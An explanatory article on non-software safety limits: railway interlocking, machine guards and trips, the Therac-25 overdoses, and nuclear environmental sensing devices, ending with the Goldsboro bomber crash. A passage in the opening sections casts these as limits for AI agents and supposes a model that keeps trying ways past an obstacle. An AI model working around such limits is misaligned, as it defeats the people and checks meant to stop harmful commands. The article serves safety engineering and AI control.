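# Hardware interlocks and permissive action links as non-software safety limits

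## What interlocks and permissive action links are

An interlock is a device that prevents an action unless another part of the system is in the required state. A microwave oven has one that stops it from heating while the door is open. A permissive action link, or PAL, is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon system that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. Railway engineers developed interlocks in the 1840s and 1850s. American weapons laboratories developed PALs in the early 1960s, largely out of worry about bombs stationed with allied forces.

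Interlocks and permissive action links can both serve as non-software limits, which are restrictions that act from outside the controlled software and that the software cannot change. Designers built most such limits to restrain human operators or ordinary control programs. AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by issuing commands to tools, machines or accounts, now need them too. If a model has already issued a harmful command, something other than the model has to stop it.

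### The railway lever frame

Points (switches, in American usage) are the movable rails that send a train onto one track or another. On the earliest railways, a man walked to each set and moved it by hand. Companies then saved labour by running rods and wires from the points and signals to a single cabin. According to *Principles of Interlocking*, a technical history of the subject, this was dangerous because the signalman could pull the wrong lever and could no longer see whether distant points had closed properly. Of all the possible ways to work the levers, "most were useless, and many positively dangerous".

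In 1859 Colonel Yolland, the government's inspecting officer, refused to approve the arrangements at Willesden Junction in London until the railway interlocked its points with its signals. Austin Chambers and the firm Stevens and Sons supplied a frame in which the signalman moved the points with hand levers and the signals with foot stirrups. *On the Fixed Signals of Railways* (Rapier, 1874) describes the mechanism. Each points lever slid a flat metal plate under the stirrups. Each stirrup had a leg, and the signal could move only if that leg passed down through a hole in the plate.

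Suppose a train is due on the branch while the points are set for the main line and the main-line stirrup is down. The signalman cannot give the branch train its signal because there is solid metal under the branch stirrup. He cannot move the points lever either, because the main-line stirrup's leg stands in a hole in the plate and pins it. He first has to let that stirrup rise, which returns the main-line signal to danger and frees the plate. When he pulls the lever, the plate slides forward, bringing solid metal under the main-line stirrup and a hole under the branch one. He can then tread down the branch stirrup to give the signal, and its leg pins the plate, locking the points.

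Interlocking depends on the order in which parts move. John Saxby's frame of 1856 tied points and signals together so that one pull moved both. Rapier explained that this coupling was not enough because sometimes the signal moved and the points did not. He called parts coupled this way "connected" and reserved "interlocked" for an arrangement in which a signal cannot start moving towards safety until the points have finished moving, and the points cannot start until every signal concerned is fully at danger.

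Historians disagree about which railway interlocking was the first, partly because they define the term differently. Rapier chose the one at East Retford in 1852, installed after a train was signalled to start while the points in front of it were still open. It used a flat bar that moved with the points past the foot of the signal post and had one hole for the signal's rod. *Principles of Interlocking* dates a French design by Pierre-Auguste Vignier to 1855 but calls Willesden the first interlocking in the modern sense, while Minnis (2012), in *Railway Signal Boxes*, describes Saxby's 1856 patent as a significant advance.

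For larger layouts, the rules need to be written down before anyone cuts the metal. *Principles of Interlocking* uses the example of a junction with four signal levers and one points lever. A lever is "normal" when it is back in the frame and "reversed" when the signalman has pulled it forward.

| Lever reversed | Its job | Holds normal | Holds reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Signal for a train going straight on | 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
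| 2 | Signal for a train turning onto the branch | 3, 4 | 5 (points) |
| 3 | Signal for a train arriving along the main line | 5 (points) | none |
| 4 | Signal for a train arriving from the branch | none | 5 (points) |

Every lock works in both directions. Because lever 1 reversed holds lever 2 normal, lever 2 reversed also holds lever 1 normal. Five levers with two positions each have 32 combinations, and the locks in these four rows allow only six. In four of those, only one signal is clear and the points are set correctly for it. In the other two, every signal is at danger and the points may be set either way.

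A plain mechanical frame like this acts only on the parts it touches. Its bars link levers to other levers, and nothing in it detects a train. At Quintinshill in 1915, a signalman forgot he had routed a slow train into the path of an express, and the collision killed 230 people by railway writer Christian Wolmar's count.

The metal parts of an interlock also wear and bend. Rapier wrote that the locks in early frames sat so far down the levers that a signalman pulling hard on a locked lever had considerable leverage over the pins and often damaged something. Designers later moved the lock to the small spring catch that holds the lever in place, so that pulling on the lever no longer strained the lock. In its RailSafe procedures, Sydney's railway still tells staff not to force a lever.

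### Safe states, fail-safe design and trips

Factory machines use the same idea, with electrical contacts instead of plates. In *Guarding (general advice)*, Britain's safety regulator, HSE, advises owners of machines with interlocked guards to check that the machine cannot start until the guard is in position and that opening the guard stops it.

STFC, a British research body, describes how interlocks usually work in its laboratories. Sensors and logic detect a dangerous condition, and then a final element, such as a heavy-duty switch called a contactor, brings the system to a safe state. The final element typically cuts the supply to an actuator, such as a motor, valve or beam, which turns a command into a physical effect. Many STFC interlocks have no electronics and rely on trapped keys. Typically, the same key opens the door to a dangerous room and keeps the power switch on, so the door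 can't be open while the power is on.

A system's safe state is the condition in which it can do no harm, often with its power removed. A device is fail-safe if a fault in the device leaves the system in that state. The trade magazine ISHN compares two similar-looking guard switches. In one, the closed guard presses a plunger, and a spring opens the contacts when the guard swings away. If the spring breaks or the contacts weld together, the motor keeps running with the guard open. In the other, a cam on the hinge forces the contacts apart as the guard opens, and the spring only closes them again. If that spring breaks, the machine will not start, so some production is lost but no one is injured.

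*Guidelines for Application and Use of Interlock Safety Devices* (1981), published by NIOSH, the American institute for workplace safety research, describes a press that was supposed to work only while its operators held down two palm buttons. In October 1967, it came down on a worker's left hand while he was pressing only one, because the case of the other button's switch had broken.

NIOSH defines a fail-safe system as one that stays in a safe condition no matter when, where or how any single failure occurs in the interlock. A second switch can achieve this, but if one of the two fails and nobody notices, the machine is running on a single switch.

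Cutting the power is not always safe, either, because a crane may be holding a load in the air. European Union rules for machinery require that loads cannot fall freely even if the power supply fails completely, and that a vehicle with power-assisted steering can still be steered until it stops. An aircraft in flight with its engines off is not in a safe state until it lands. The designer therefore has to decide on each machine's safe state before wiring an interlock to reach it.

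A trip is an automatic shutdown that happens when a measured quantity crosses a fixed threshold. In one of NIOSH's examples, ultraviolet detectors monitor a furnace flame, and a valve shuts off the fuel if the flame goes out. An interlock prevents a forbidden combination of conditions from arising, while a trip stops a running process after it has crossed the threshold. The threshold needs a margin because the pressure or temperature may keep rising during the shutdown. Trips can also jam, and a jammed trip can look just like a working one until it is needed. One of the examples in SHP's *How interlocked guards often fail* is a jammed trip on the kind of device that should stop a pair of rollers when they draw in a finger.

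Usage in the trade is looser than these definitions. NIOSH counts trips as interlocks because it applies the word to any device that keeps an installed system safe "without operator intervention".

### How far a limit stands from the software

A limit that shares nothing with the software it restrains cannot fail because of a bug in that software. The more the two share, the weaker this protection gets. For example, European Union rules require a powered cart whose driver walks with it to move at a speed that suits walking, and a manufacturer could meet this requirement in at least five ways.

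| Kind of limit | How it keeps the cart to walking pace | What could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| A machine too weak to do harm | The motor and gears cannot turn the wheels any faster | A bigger motor, or a steep hill |
| A mechanical stop | A centrifugal brake grips when the shaft spins too fast | Wear, or someone with a spanner |
| A separately wired circuit | A speed switch opens a relay in the motor's supply | A welded contact, or a bypass wire |
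| A separate programmable safety controller | A second computer with its own speed sensor cuts the supply | A fault in its program, or anyone able to reprogram it |
| A check in the same program | The driving program compares the speed with a limit before each command | Any bug in that program, or any change to it |

The table ranks limits by how much of each one a fault in the driving program could remove, not by general reliability. A neglected brake may well fail more often than a carefully tested safety controller. In the last row, a fault could remove the entire limit, as happened with the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s that gave several patients massive overdoses.

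One arrangement near the bottom of the table is a system of work that relies on an operator and the control system to keep a machine still while someone is inside the danger zone. Britain's HSE rates this "unacceptable" in *Hierarchy of risk reduction measures* because better safeguards are reasonably practicable. NIOSH's 1981 guidelines mention software interlocks only in a footnote, which states that they should have the same attributes as physical interlocks.

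Much hardware contains firmware, a program stored in the device's own memory. Most railway interlockings installed since the late 1980s are computers that use program logic in place of wired relays. Their makers often put that logic in read-only memory to make it hard to alter. Motor drives and speed sensors may also contain small processors. A device labelled "hardware" is therefore not a non-software limit if the software it is meant to restrain can rewrite its firmware, for instance through a network update.

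### Safety and security

Engineers use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against a determined opponent. A device can provide a lot of safety but very little security. In one of NIOSH's court cases, a machine for trimming plastic bottles shut off whenever someone opened its clear plastic doors. A rod and eight bolts held the doors on. The manager had them removed to give workers easier access to jammed bottles, and the trimmer later started while a worker was reaching in, injuring her hand. The doors would have protected her from her own careless reach, but they couldn't prevent a manager from having them removed.

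Interlocks are mainly for safety. Rapier presented railway interlocks as a guard against "almost every variety of error" by the people working the points and signals. Environmental sensing devices (ESDs) block a weapon's arming until they sense conditions typical of real delivery, such as launch acceleration. They are also mainly for safety, though they hinder a thief who has the warhead but not the missile. PALs are for security, since they have to keep a weapon useless to someone who has it and wants to fire it but lacks the code.

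AI agents are harder to place. A model produces output, usually text, and a surrounding program picks out the parts formatted as commands and carries them out by running code, calling a web service or sending a message to a machine's controller. If the controller accepts the message, a motor turns or a valve opens. If the program holds the credentials for a bank account, it can send a payment order in the same way, and the order may not show whether a person or a model wrote it. Some of these commands will be mistakes, like a tired signalman pulling the wrong lever, and an interlock suits those. Others may come from a model that is trying one way after another to get past an obstacle. A limit that has to withstand those attempts needs some of the properties that the designers of PALs sought.

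## Deciding what software must not guard alone

Most commands in a program cause no lasting harm when they go wrong, and putting a physical limit on every one would cost too much. A designer therefore has to decide which commands need a limit outside the software before choosing what kind to use.

The Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, a widely cited case, overdosed six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Earlier models had hardware that prevented the beam from firing in a dangerous configuration, but the Therac-25's designers relied mostly on software. Leveson and Turner, in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993), reconstructed events from lawsuits, letters and government records. The manufacturer kept its code private, and some of the causes are still uncertain.

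### The turntable and the beam

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of electrons. Doctors use the electrons directly on tumours near the skin. For deeper tumours, the machine drives the beam into a target, which gives off X-rays. The Therac-25 could do both, so a hospital needed only one machine.

A turntable with three working positions moved the right equipment into the beam's path. In the electron position, magnets spread the narrow beam until it was weak enough to use on a patient. In the X-ray position, the beam hit a target to produce X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter evened them out. The filter absorbed so much that the machine had to run the beam at about 100 times the current it used for electrons. In the field-light position, the beam was supposed to stay off while a mirror in its path and an ordinary light showed the operator where it would fall.

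The danger was a beam at X-ray strength without the target and filter in front of it. The patient would then receive a concentrated stream of electrons at a current meant for use with both in place. The ion chambers that measured the dose were also mounted on the turntable, and the field-light position had none. A wrong turntable position could therefore remove both the protection and the dose measurement.

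### What the manufacturer left out

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company that mainly built nuclear reactors, had developed two earlier machines with the French firm CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 produced X-rays and electrons. Both were older CGR accelerators with a minicomputer added for convenience, and their hardware could work without it. The Therac-20 had mechanical interlocks and independent circuits that monitored the spreading of the electron beam.

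AECL designed the Therac-25 for computer control from the start and began selling it in late 1982. Its engineers decided not to duplicate all the safety hardware from older machines. Three switches reported the turntable's position to the computer, which checked the position, moved the turntable and turned on the beam. An interlock system could still cut the power after a hardware fault, but no separate device checked that the beam matched the turntable's position.

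One person wrote the Therac-25 program over several years, starting from Therac-6 code that dated to 1972. AECL also borrowed Therac-20 routines for the electron mode. The software had very little documentation. At a meeting of hospital users, AECL's quality assurance manager said it had 2,700 hours of testing. When users pressed him, he explained that he meant 2,700 hours of use.

In March 1983, AECL analysed the machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back through the failures that could produce it. The analysts assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and left out any that remained. They considered only computer errors caused by faulty components or random disturbances, such as electromagnetic noise. They gave the event "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹.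 Leveson (1995), in *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her textbook on software safety, points out that AECL's report justified neither number.

The labels on those two boxes would have misled readers into thinking the figures gave the chance that the computer chose wrongly for any reason. At best, they gave the chance that a hardware fault made it choose wrongly.

### Six overdoses on eleven machines

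AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. Overdoses occurred at four of the hospitals. A rad is a unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads, and 1,000 rads to the whole body can be fatal.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
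| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a new hip |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown, but much lower than in 1987 | Needed surgery and skin grafts; minor disability |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Became paralysed; died of complications five months later |
| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | Over 4,000 (hospital's test); 25,000 (AECL's test) | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
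| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Had terminal cancer; died in April of complications related to the overdose |

These doses are rough estimates. When clinics simulated the faults, their results varied enormously, partly because the software started different machines at very different pulse rates.

After an error, the Therac-25 could go into a "treatment suspend," which required a complete reset, or a "treatment pause," which let the operator continue with the same settings by pressing the "P" key. The operator could do this up to five times before the machine forced a reset. Operators often resumed treatment this way. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and most malfunctions did not involve patient safety.

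At Hamilton, the machine stopped after five seconds and displayed "no dose". The operator pressed "P" four times, and each time the machine stopped with the same message. In the first Tyler accident, the display showed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to find help when she pressed "P", and the second burst hit him too.

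Pressing "P" was a sensible response to what the operators could see. The intense, unspread beam had overwhelmed the ion chambers, so they gave a low reading, and a massive overdose looked on the console like a treatment that had barely begun.

### Two faults in the program

The Therac-25's program ran several tasks at once, and they passed information to one another through shared memory. In such a program, the result can depend on which task reaches a piece of data first. Programmers call this a race condition. Leveson and Turner traced the Tyler overdoses to one, using the description that AECL gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices:

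1. The operator types "x" for X-rays by mistake, fills in the rest of the prescription and moves the cursor to the command line at the bottom of the screen. The keyboard task records that data entry is complete.
2. The data-entry routine looks up the beam settings for X-rays and starts setting the bending magnets, which takes about 8 seconds.
3. The operator notices the mistake, moves the cursor up, changes "x" to "e" for electrons and returns to the command line, all within those 8 seconds.
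4. A delay routine runs several times while the magnets are being set. It looks for edits only while a certain flag is on, and it turns that flag off at the end of its first run. It misses any edit made after that.
5. A separate task reads the corrected mode and moves the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finishes and the program moves on. The screen and the turntable are now both in electron mode, but the beam settings are still those for X-rays.

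The program seems to have had no check for this mismatch. The console displayed "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on.

Only a fast typist could trigger the fault. After the second accident, the Tyler physicist Fritz Hager worked with the operator to recreate what she had done, and he had to practise before he could produce Malfunction 54 at will. An AECL engineer couldn't reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type. Someone testing the machine carefully, one field at a time, would never have seen it.

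A different fault caused the 1987 Yakima overdose. Once the operator had entered a prescription, a set-up routine ran several hundred times while it waited for the rest of the machine to be ready. On each pass it added one to a variable called Class3. The program checked the turntable's position only if Class3 was not zero. Class3 occupied a single byte, which can hold no number higher than 255, so on every 256th pass it rolled over to zero and the program skipped the check.

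That day, the operator had put the turntable in the field-light position to line up the patient. The "set" command should have returned it to its treatment position, but AECL concluded that he gave the command at the moment Class3 rolled over. The beam then came on at its full 25 million electron volts with only the mirror in its path. AECL repaired the software by giving Class3 a fixed value on each pass instead of adding one.

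Nobody knows which faults caused the first three overdoses. An FDA official thought Hamilton was probably an earlier case of the Yakima fault.

### The same bug on the Therac-20

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago's radiation therapy centre, wondered whether his Therac-20 had the same problem. The centre used the machine for teaching. Whenever a new class started, fuses and breakers tripped, sometimes three times a week, and then the trouble stopped for months. Borger realised that beginners make many mistakes and correct them in unusual ways. He tried different editing sequences and found that some of them blew the fuses because of the same bug.

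On the Therac-20, independent circuits monitored how the electron beam was spread and could keep it from turning on, so the bug that killed two patients at Tyler was only a nuisance in Chicago.

This comparison is unusually good for accident evidence because two machines had the same error and only one had the separate hardware. The machines also differed in other ways, but Borger's work shows how the hardware made the difference in this case. The comparison covers only the Tyler fault.

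The Therac-20 also shows that good hardware protection can hide software faults. Its fuses had been blowing ever since the centre acquired it, but nobody traced the problem to the software until Borger investigated. Nobody had been hurt, so there was little pressure to find the cause. Meanwhile, AECL had reused Therac-20 routines in a machine without the same protection. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson (2017) argues that whether software is safe depends on the system around it. Years of safe use on one machine may show only that its interlocks were working. An engineer who wants to remove an interlock should first find out how often it has operated and why.

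### The hardware that came late

AECL couldn't reproduce the Hamilton fault and suspected one of the three turntable switches. It changed the design so that a single failed switch could no longer give a false position, and told hospitals that this had improved safety by a factor of at least 100,000. But it told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause, so the figure described a repair to a fault that may never have happened. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that, given such an improvement, the staff had not believed the accelerator could have caused their first patient's burns.

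In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended a system separate from the computer to verify the turntable's position. He suggested a potentiometer, a variable resistor that can measure how far a shaft has turned. Canada's Radiation Protection Bureau asked AECL for an independent position interlock in November. The clinic's lawyer asked again in January 1986 and reported four incidents with the turntable at Hamilton. AECL did not install one. The bureau had also asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions force a full reset, so that operators could no longer press "P". AECL instead reduced the number of retries from five to three.

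An interlock that blocked the beam unless the turntable was in a treatment position would probably have prevented the 1987 Yakima overdose. It might not have prevented the deaths at Tyler, because the turntable there was in the electron position, which matched the prescription on the screen. To catch the Tyler fault, the hardware would have had to compare the turntable position with the beam settings or measure the beam itself.

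Some users had already added their own hardware. The Vancouver clinic had fitted an interlock that checked the current from the electron gun. At a users' meeting in 1986, AECL's representative called the interlock redundant, but the users disagreed.

AECL first responded to the Tyler accidents on 15 April 1986 with a letter telling hospitals to stop using the up-arrow key, remove its cap and fix the contacts open with electrical tape. This physically limited what the operator could type but did not limit the beam. The FDA objected that the letter did not describe the defect or the danger, and it ordered AECL to produce a corrective action plan.

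The first version of the plan for the Therac-25, in June 1986, included a new circuit board. The machine already had a trip for excessive radiation, but it worked through the software and needed three high readings in a row, which took 0.3 seconds. By then the patient had received the overdose. The new board compared the signals from the ion chambers with a fixed threshold. After one high pulse, and without involving the software, it blocked the trigger to the modulator, which pulses the beam. Only administrative staff could reset it.

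The new trip would still let one high pulse through. It also depended on ion chambers mounted on the turntable, which may be why users asked for a fixed chamber as well. The hospital in Halifax installed one on its own.

None of this was in place when the second Yakima patient received his overdose, nine months after the Tyler accidents. An AECL manager told the FDA that the planned changes would have prevented the overdose. In an internal memo of February 1987, the director of the FDA's radiological products division wrote that his staff could not possibly find every way the software might fail. The agency told AECL that the turntable needed a hardware interlock. It also asked the company to recommend that hospitals stop using the machine for routine treatment until it had completed an approved plan, and AECL wrote to the hospitals ten days later.

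AECL issued the final plan in July 1987. Among its changes were:

- a hardware circuit to shut off the beam after a single high pulse
- a block on the beam whenever the turntable was in the field-light position or between positions
- an interlock with the bending magnet, to ensure that the target and filter were in place for X-rays
- a potentiometer to show operators exactly where the turntable was
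- a full reset, with all settings entered again, after any interruption related to dose

The interlock with the bending magnet addressed the kind of mismatch that occurred at Tyler. But hardware also needs checking. When the FDA reviewed an earlier version of the plan, it found that AECL had swapped "high" and "low" signals in its description of the turntable interlock circuit.

### Did removing the interlocks cause the deaths?

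People often draw a simple lesson from the Therac-25, that patients died because the manufacturer removed the interlocks. The Therac-20 supports this lesson, at least for the accidents in Tyler. Leveson and Turner also advise engineers not to remove standard hardware interlocks when they add computer control.

However, they reject the idea of a single cause and list four contributing factors: management that did not follow up accident reports, overconfidence in software combined with the removal of interlocks, poor software engineering, and unrealistic risk assessments that people trusted.

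The other factors explain why the overdoses continued for 19 months. After the first accident, the physicist in Marietta asked AECL whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it. Three days later, AECL's engineers told him it could not. In February 1986, AECL assured Yakima there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had known about the Hamilton overdose since the previous July. According to the Tyler physicist, AECL told him the same thing in March. A serious investigation after the first or second overdose might have spared the later patients, even without new hardware.

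Both accounts can be right. An independent check on the beam could have stopped the Tyler overdoses whatever AECL's managers did, but those managers had decided that the machine didn't need one, and they made the same decision after the Hamilton accident. A company that investigates accidents badly and trusts its own numbers will probably also choose its interlocks badly.

An accident in Poland shows that having an interlock is not enough. On 27 February 2001, a power cut stopped a linear accelerator in Białystok during a treatment. Staff checked its controls, restarted it and resumed treatment. They stopped after two of the next patients felt itching and burning. Five people had received overdoses, and all later needed surgery. The machine was a Polish version of the French Neptune, the CGR accelerator on which the Therac-6 was based. The International Atomic Energy Agency's report *Accidental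 Overexposure of Radiotherapy Patients in Białystok* (2004) attributes the accident to a combination of hardware faults.

A fuse in the power supply to the dose monitors had failed. With the monitors not working properly, the machine drove its electron gun current to the maximum, and the limit on that current was set too high to help. An interlock should have stopped the treatment from starting, but one of its diodes had also failed and nobody had noticed. When investigators recreated these conditions, they found that an ordinary prescription could deliver 100 grays (10,000 rads) or more, in the same range as the Therac-25 overdoses. As at Tyler, the display showed less radiation than normal.

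The IAEA cites an international standard that requires manufacturers to design accelerators so that no single fault creates a hazard. The standard also requires that the protection against excessive dose rates be testable before or between treatments. The Polish machine was designed before that standard existed.

Leveson writes in her retrospective that the Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents came from coding errors. She adds that in almost all other software accidents, the program did what its specification required, but the specification was wrong. An interlock can have the same flaw, since someone has to specify the condition it checks. The position check that AECL refused to install, for example, could have worked as specified and still missed the Tyler fault.

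She also found that engineers were still replacing hardware backups with software in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear power plants and weapons, and that software often controlled the backups that remained. She objects to risk assessments based on predicted probabilities and prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only verifiable evidence, such as measurements and test results. The Navy lost a submarine about every three years before it created the programme in 1963, and in the following 54 years it lost none that the programme covered. That record is impressive, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from banning probabilities.

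### Which single command could do irreversible harm?

Leveson and Turner propose that engineers treat all the software in a system as a single component and never let one error in it cause a catastrophe. A designer can apply this by asking whether each command the software can issue could cause irreversible harm if it were wrong.

On the Therac-25, "beam on" fails this test because it could deliver thousands of rads in under a second, before any operator could react. Many other errors pass it. For example, users complained that the machine often gave 10 to 30 per cent too little radiation. This was a serious defect, but the first Tyler patient's treatment was due to last six and a half weeks, which would have left staff some time to notice and correct an underdose.

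The designer has to consider each command in every state the machine could be in. At Tyler and at Yakima, "beam on" was a normal command that the operators meant to give. It was deadly because of where the turntable was and how strong the beam was when the command arrived. A designer who imagined each command arriving only at the right moment would have missed the danger.

The designer should also assume that the program's own checks fail along with the command. AECL did this in its safety analysis after the accidents. It treated any combination of software faults as one event, and if software had caused the initial failure, it assumed that no other software would limit the damage.

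AECL then hired an outside consultant to inspect the code for the most dangerous functions. The consultant judged the code for shutting off the beam straightforward and found no way for it to go wrong, so AECL added no further interlocks there. Leveson and Turner doubt that anyone could be so sure about any part of such a complicated program. The consultant also found no errors in the code for spreading the beam and selecting its energy, but that code was complex and the inspection was short, so he could not express much confidence in it. AECL fitted interlocks that did not depend on the computer for these two functions, because a mistake in either could severely injure a patient and nobody could show that the code was reliable.

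If one wrong command could do irreversible harm, the limit on it belongs outside the software. That limit also needs a sensor that still reads correctly in the worst conditions the machine can produce. The Therac-25's ion chambers gave their lowest readings when patients were receiving the most radiation.

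## Making an action depend on physical conditions

The interlocks that AECL finally fitted to the Therac-25 compared one part of the machine with another. A limit can also depend on conditions outside the machine, so that an action is impossible until the surroundings are suitable. A thrust reverser, for example, slows an aircraft after landing by turning a jet engine's exhaust forwards. Manufacturers design it to stay shut until sensors detect that the aircraft is on the ground.

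A limit of this kind can fail by permitting the action in the wrong place or by blocking it in the right one. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, credits the writer Eric Schlosser with the point that a state wants a nuclear weapon to go off always when ordered and never at any other time, two requirements that can conflict.

### Sensors in missile warheads

Early American bombs did not need such sensors because crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use. Plummer and Greenwood (1998) write in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* that the weapon did not physically exist until someone assembled it. Assembly was too slow once the United States feared a surprise attack, so from 1957 the country deployed weapons with the nuclear material permanently sealed inside. Safety then depended much more on electrical switches.

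William Stevens was an engineer at Sandia, the laboratory that designs the arming and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. In *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, Stevens (2001) describes how environmental sensing devices (ESDs) came to be used in warheads. In January 1958 he briefed an Air Force safety group on a warhead for the country's first long-range missiles. Its designers considered it inert without two signals that the missile would send only after launch. The group warned in its report that a person with some equipment, a little time and knowledge of the circuits could still set off this warhead, or any other it had studied, so the main protection was physical security.

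Stevens's supervisor, Robert Peurifoy, wanted protection inside the warhead as well. He had Stevens put a pair of trajectory-sensing switches in the warhead's arming circuit. Sandia was developing this type of switch for a bomb, and it closed only when it sensed the right trajectory. A crash programme supplied the Air Force with conversion kits by August 1959. The main worry was mistakes by friendly troops. The director of another weapons laboratory had seen a technician probing a warhead's connector with a meter, apparently in an unauthorised test.

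The conditions an ESD senses depend on how the weapon travels. Computers Are Bad's *nuclear safety* (2023), a plain-language account of published designs, lists two typical conditions, movement over a certain distance at a certain speed and a certain change in altitude. A bomb's sensors can respond to the changing air pressure as the bomb falls. For missiles, *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) describes launch acceleration as the signal that must come before any later arming step.

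Launch acceleration is a good condition to require because little else resembles it. A crate that falls two metres off a truck hits the ground at about 6 metres per second, and the jolt is violent but lasts only a fraction of a second. A hypothetical rocket that accelerates at three times gravity for a minute gains nearly 1,800 metres per second. A sensor that needs strong acceleration for many seconds will not respond to drops, potholes or hard braking. It will not respond to an airliner either, because an airliner reaches a high speed but accelerates too gently.

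A warhead stored in a bunker, carried on a truck or stolen without its missile never goes through a launch, so its environmental sensing device (ESD) keeps it unarmed. The ESD protects less well against theft, because an expert with enough time might bypass the sensor. Later American weapons therefore require evidence of human intent as well as environmental evidence. In some, the environmental evidence passes through a stronglink, a rugged switch that blocks energy from the firing components until it receives one specific signal pattern.

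The first version of the missile ESD would have closed the arming circuit when the warhead slowed on re-entering the atmosphere. Captain Samuel Skemp, an Army officer working on the Jupiter missile, objected that this might interfere with the Army's own equipment at the critical moment. Sandia was short of time, so its engineers reversed the sensors to respond to the launch instead. Stevens argues that a safety switch should close as late as practicable, so the change gave up some protection, but the device still protected the warhead during storage, transport and handling.

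Sandia then extended ESDs to warheads bound for Europe. Some weapon designers resented the order, and the nickname "goofproofers" added to their resentment. Stevens heard that the Air Force had bluntly told a Sandia manager it had no "goof off" personnel. The switch Sandia chose for most of the stockpile was so small that one part had a tolerance of 20 millionths of an inch. Stevens lists the clean room among the inventions that came out of the effort.

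ESDs could not protect every weapon. Soldiers would have placed demolition charges by hand, so an ESD would have had no distinctive physical conditions to detect before use. Sandia had a switch that operated only after receiving a coded series of pulses, which could substitute for those conditions. That switch led to the permissive action link.

### The Goldsboro accident

Bombs are harder to protect with sensors than missile warheads are, because a bomb can fall from a bomber breaking up in the air just as it does when a crew releases it deliberately.

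On 24 January 1961 a B-52 from Seymour Johnson Air Force Base, near Goldsboro, North Carolina, was flying on airborne alert with two hydrogen bombs of about 4 megatons each. Sandia's *Accident Report of B52G Aircraft Crash Near Seymour Johnson Air Force Base* (1961) describes the accident. During refuelling over the Atlantic, the tanker's crew saw a fuel leak in the bomber's right wing. The base told the pilot to stay over the ocean and burn off fuel, but the leak grew until the aircraft lost 37,000 pounds in about two minutes. The pilot headed back and was testing the aircraft's handling at about 10,000 feet when he lost control. Five of the eight crew survived, and they said that both bombs were still aboard when they bailed out and that all the switches were at "safe".

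The aircraft broke up and the bombs fell out. A 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie, which Wellerstein quotes, explains what happened to the first bomb:

1. A pin held the bomb's arming mechanism in place. It was on a lanyard so that the crew could pull it from the cockpit. The twisting of the bomb bay pulled it instead.
2. The bomb fell from the bay, and its internal power came on as it would have in a deliberate drop.
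3. Pressure switches operated on the way down, the parachute opened and a timer ran to its end.
4. The bomb hit the ground, and the impact produced a signal to fire.
5. The arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still at "safe", and the bomb did not detonate.

Searchers found the first bomb standing upright, with its nose 18 inches into the soil and its parachute in the trees. The second bomb's parachute did not open, and its timer had run for only 12 to 15 seconds when the bomb hit a muddy field and broke apart. Workers dug down 50 feet but could not find one of its parts, which contained uranium. The Air Force bought an easement that requires permission to dig there.

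The first bomb's sensors all worked correctly. The bomb had left a bomber at altitude and was falling, but those conditions don't show whether anyone meant to drop it. Plummer and Greenwood conclude from Goldsboro and later accidents that an accident often reproduces the conditions of delivery.

The steps also depended on one another. Once the break-up had pulled the pin and thrown the bomb clear, the power supply, pressure switches and timer operated as a result, so the four were not independent safeguards. The arm/safe switch was different because it required the crew to act.

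### How close the bomb came to detonating

Sandia concluded in its 1961 accident report that the safety features of both bombs had behaved normally. But Parker Jones, a Sandia supervisor, reviewed the same facts in 1969 and wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had stood between the United States and a major catastrophe. He thought it credible that a short circuit during the break-up could have moved that switch to "arm". Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, had told a meeting in 1963 that an explosion was averted by "literally the failure of two wires to cross".

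The switch's history supports Jones. In an internal Sandia film that Wellerstein quotes, an engineer says that switches of this kind had operated inadvertently in about thirty incidents. Brodie concluded that the first bomb would have detonated if its switch had operated inadvertently before the aircraft broke up.

Maggelet (2013), who has published a history of nuclear weapons accidents based on declassified records, writes that the bomb was "not at all" close to detonating. He points out that arming and dropping a bomb took the crew at least 19 steps and required two people in different parts of the aircraft. He also counts two safety switches besides the arm/safe switch.

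When searchers dug up the second bomb from the 1961 Goldsboro accident, its arm/safe switch read "armed". A second Sandia analysis, summarised in the National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014), found that the impact had turned the indicator and wrecked the contacts that the bomb needed to fire. The bomb's timer had not finished running either.

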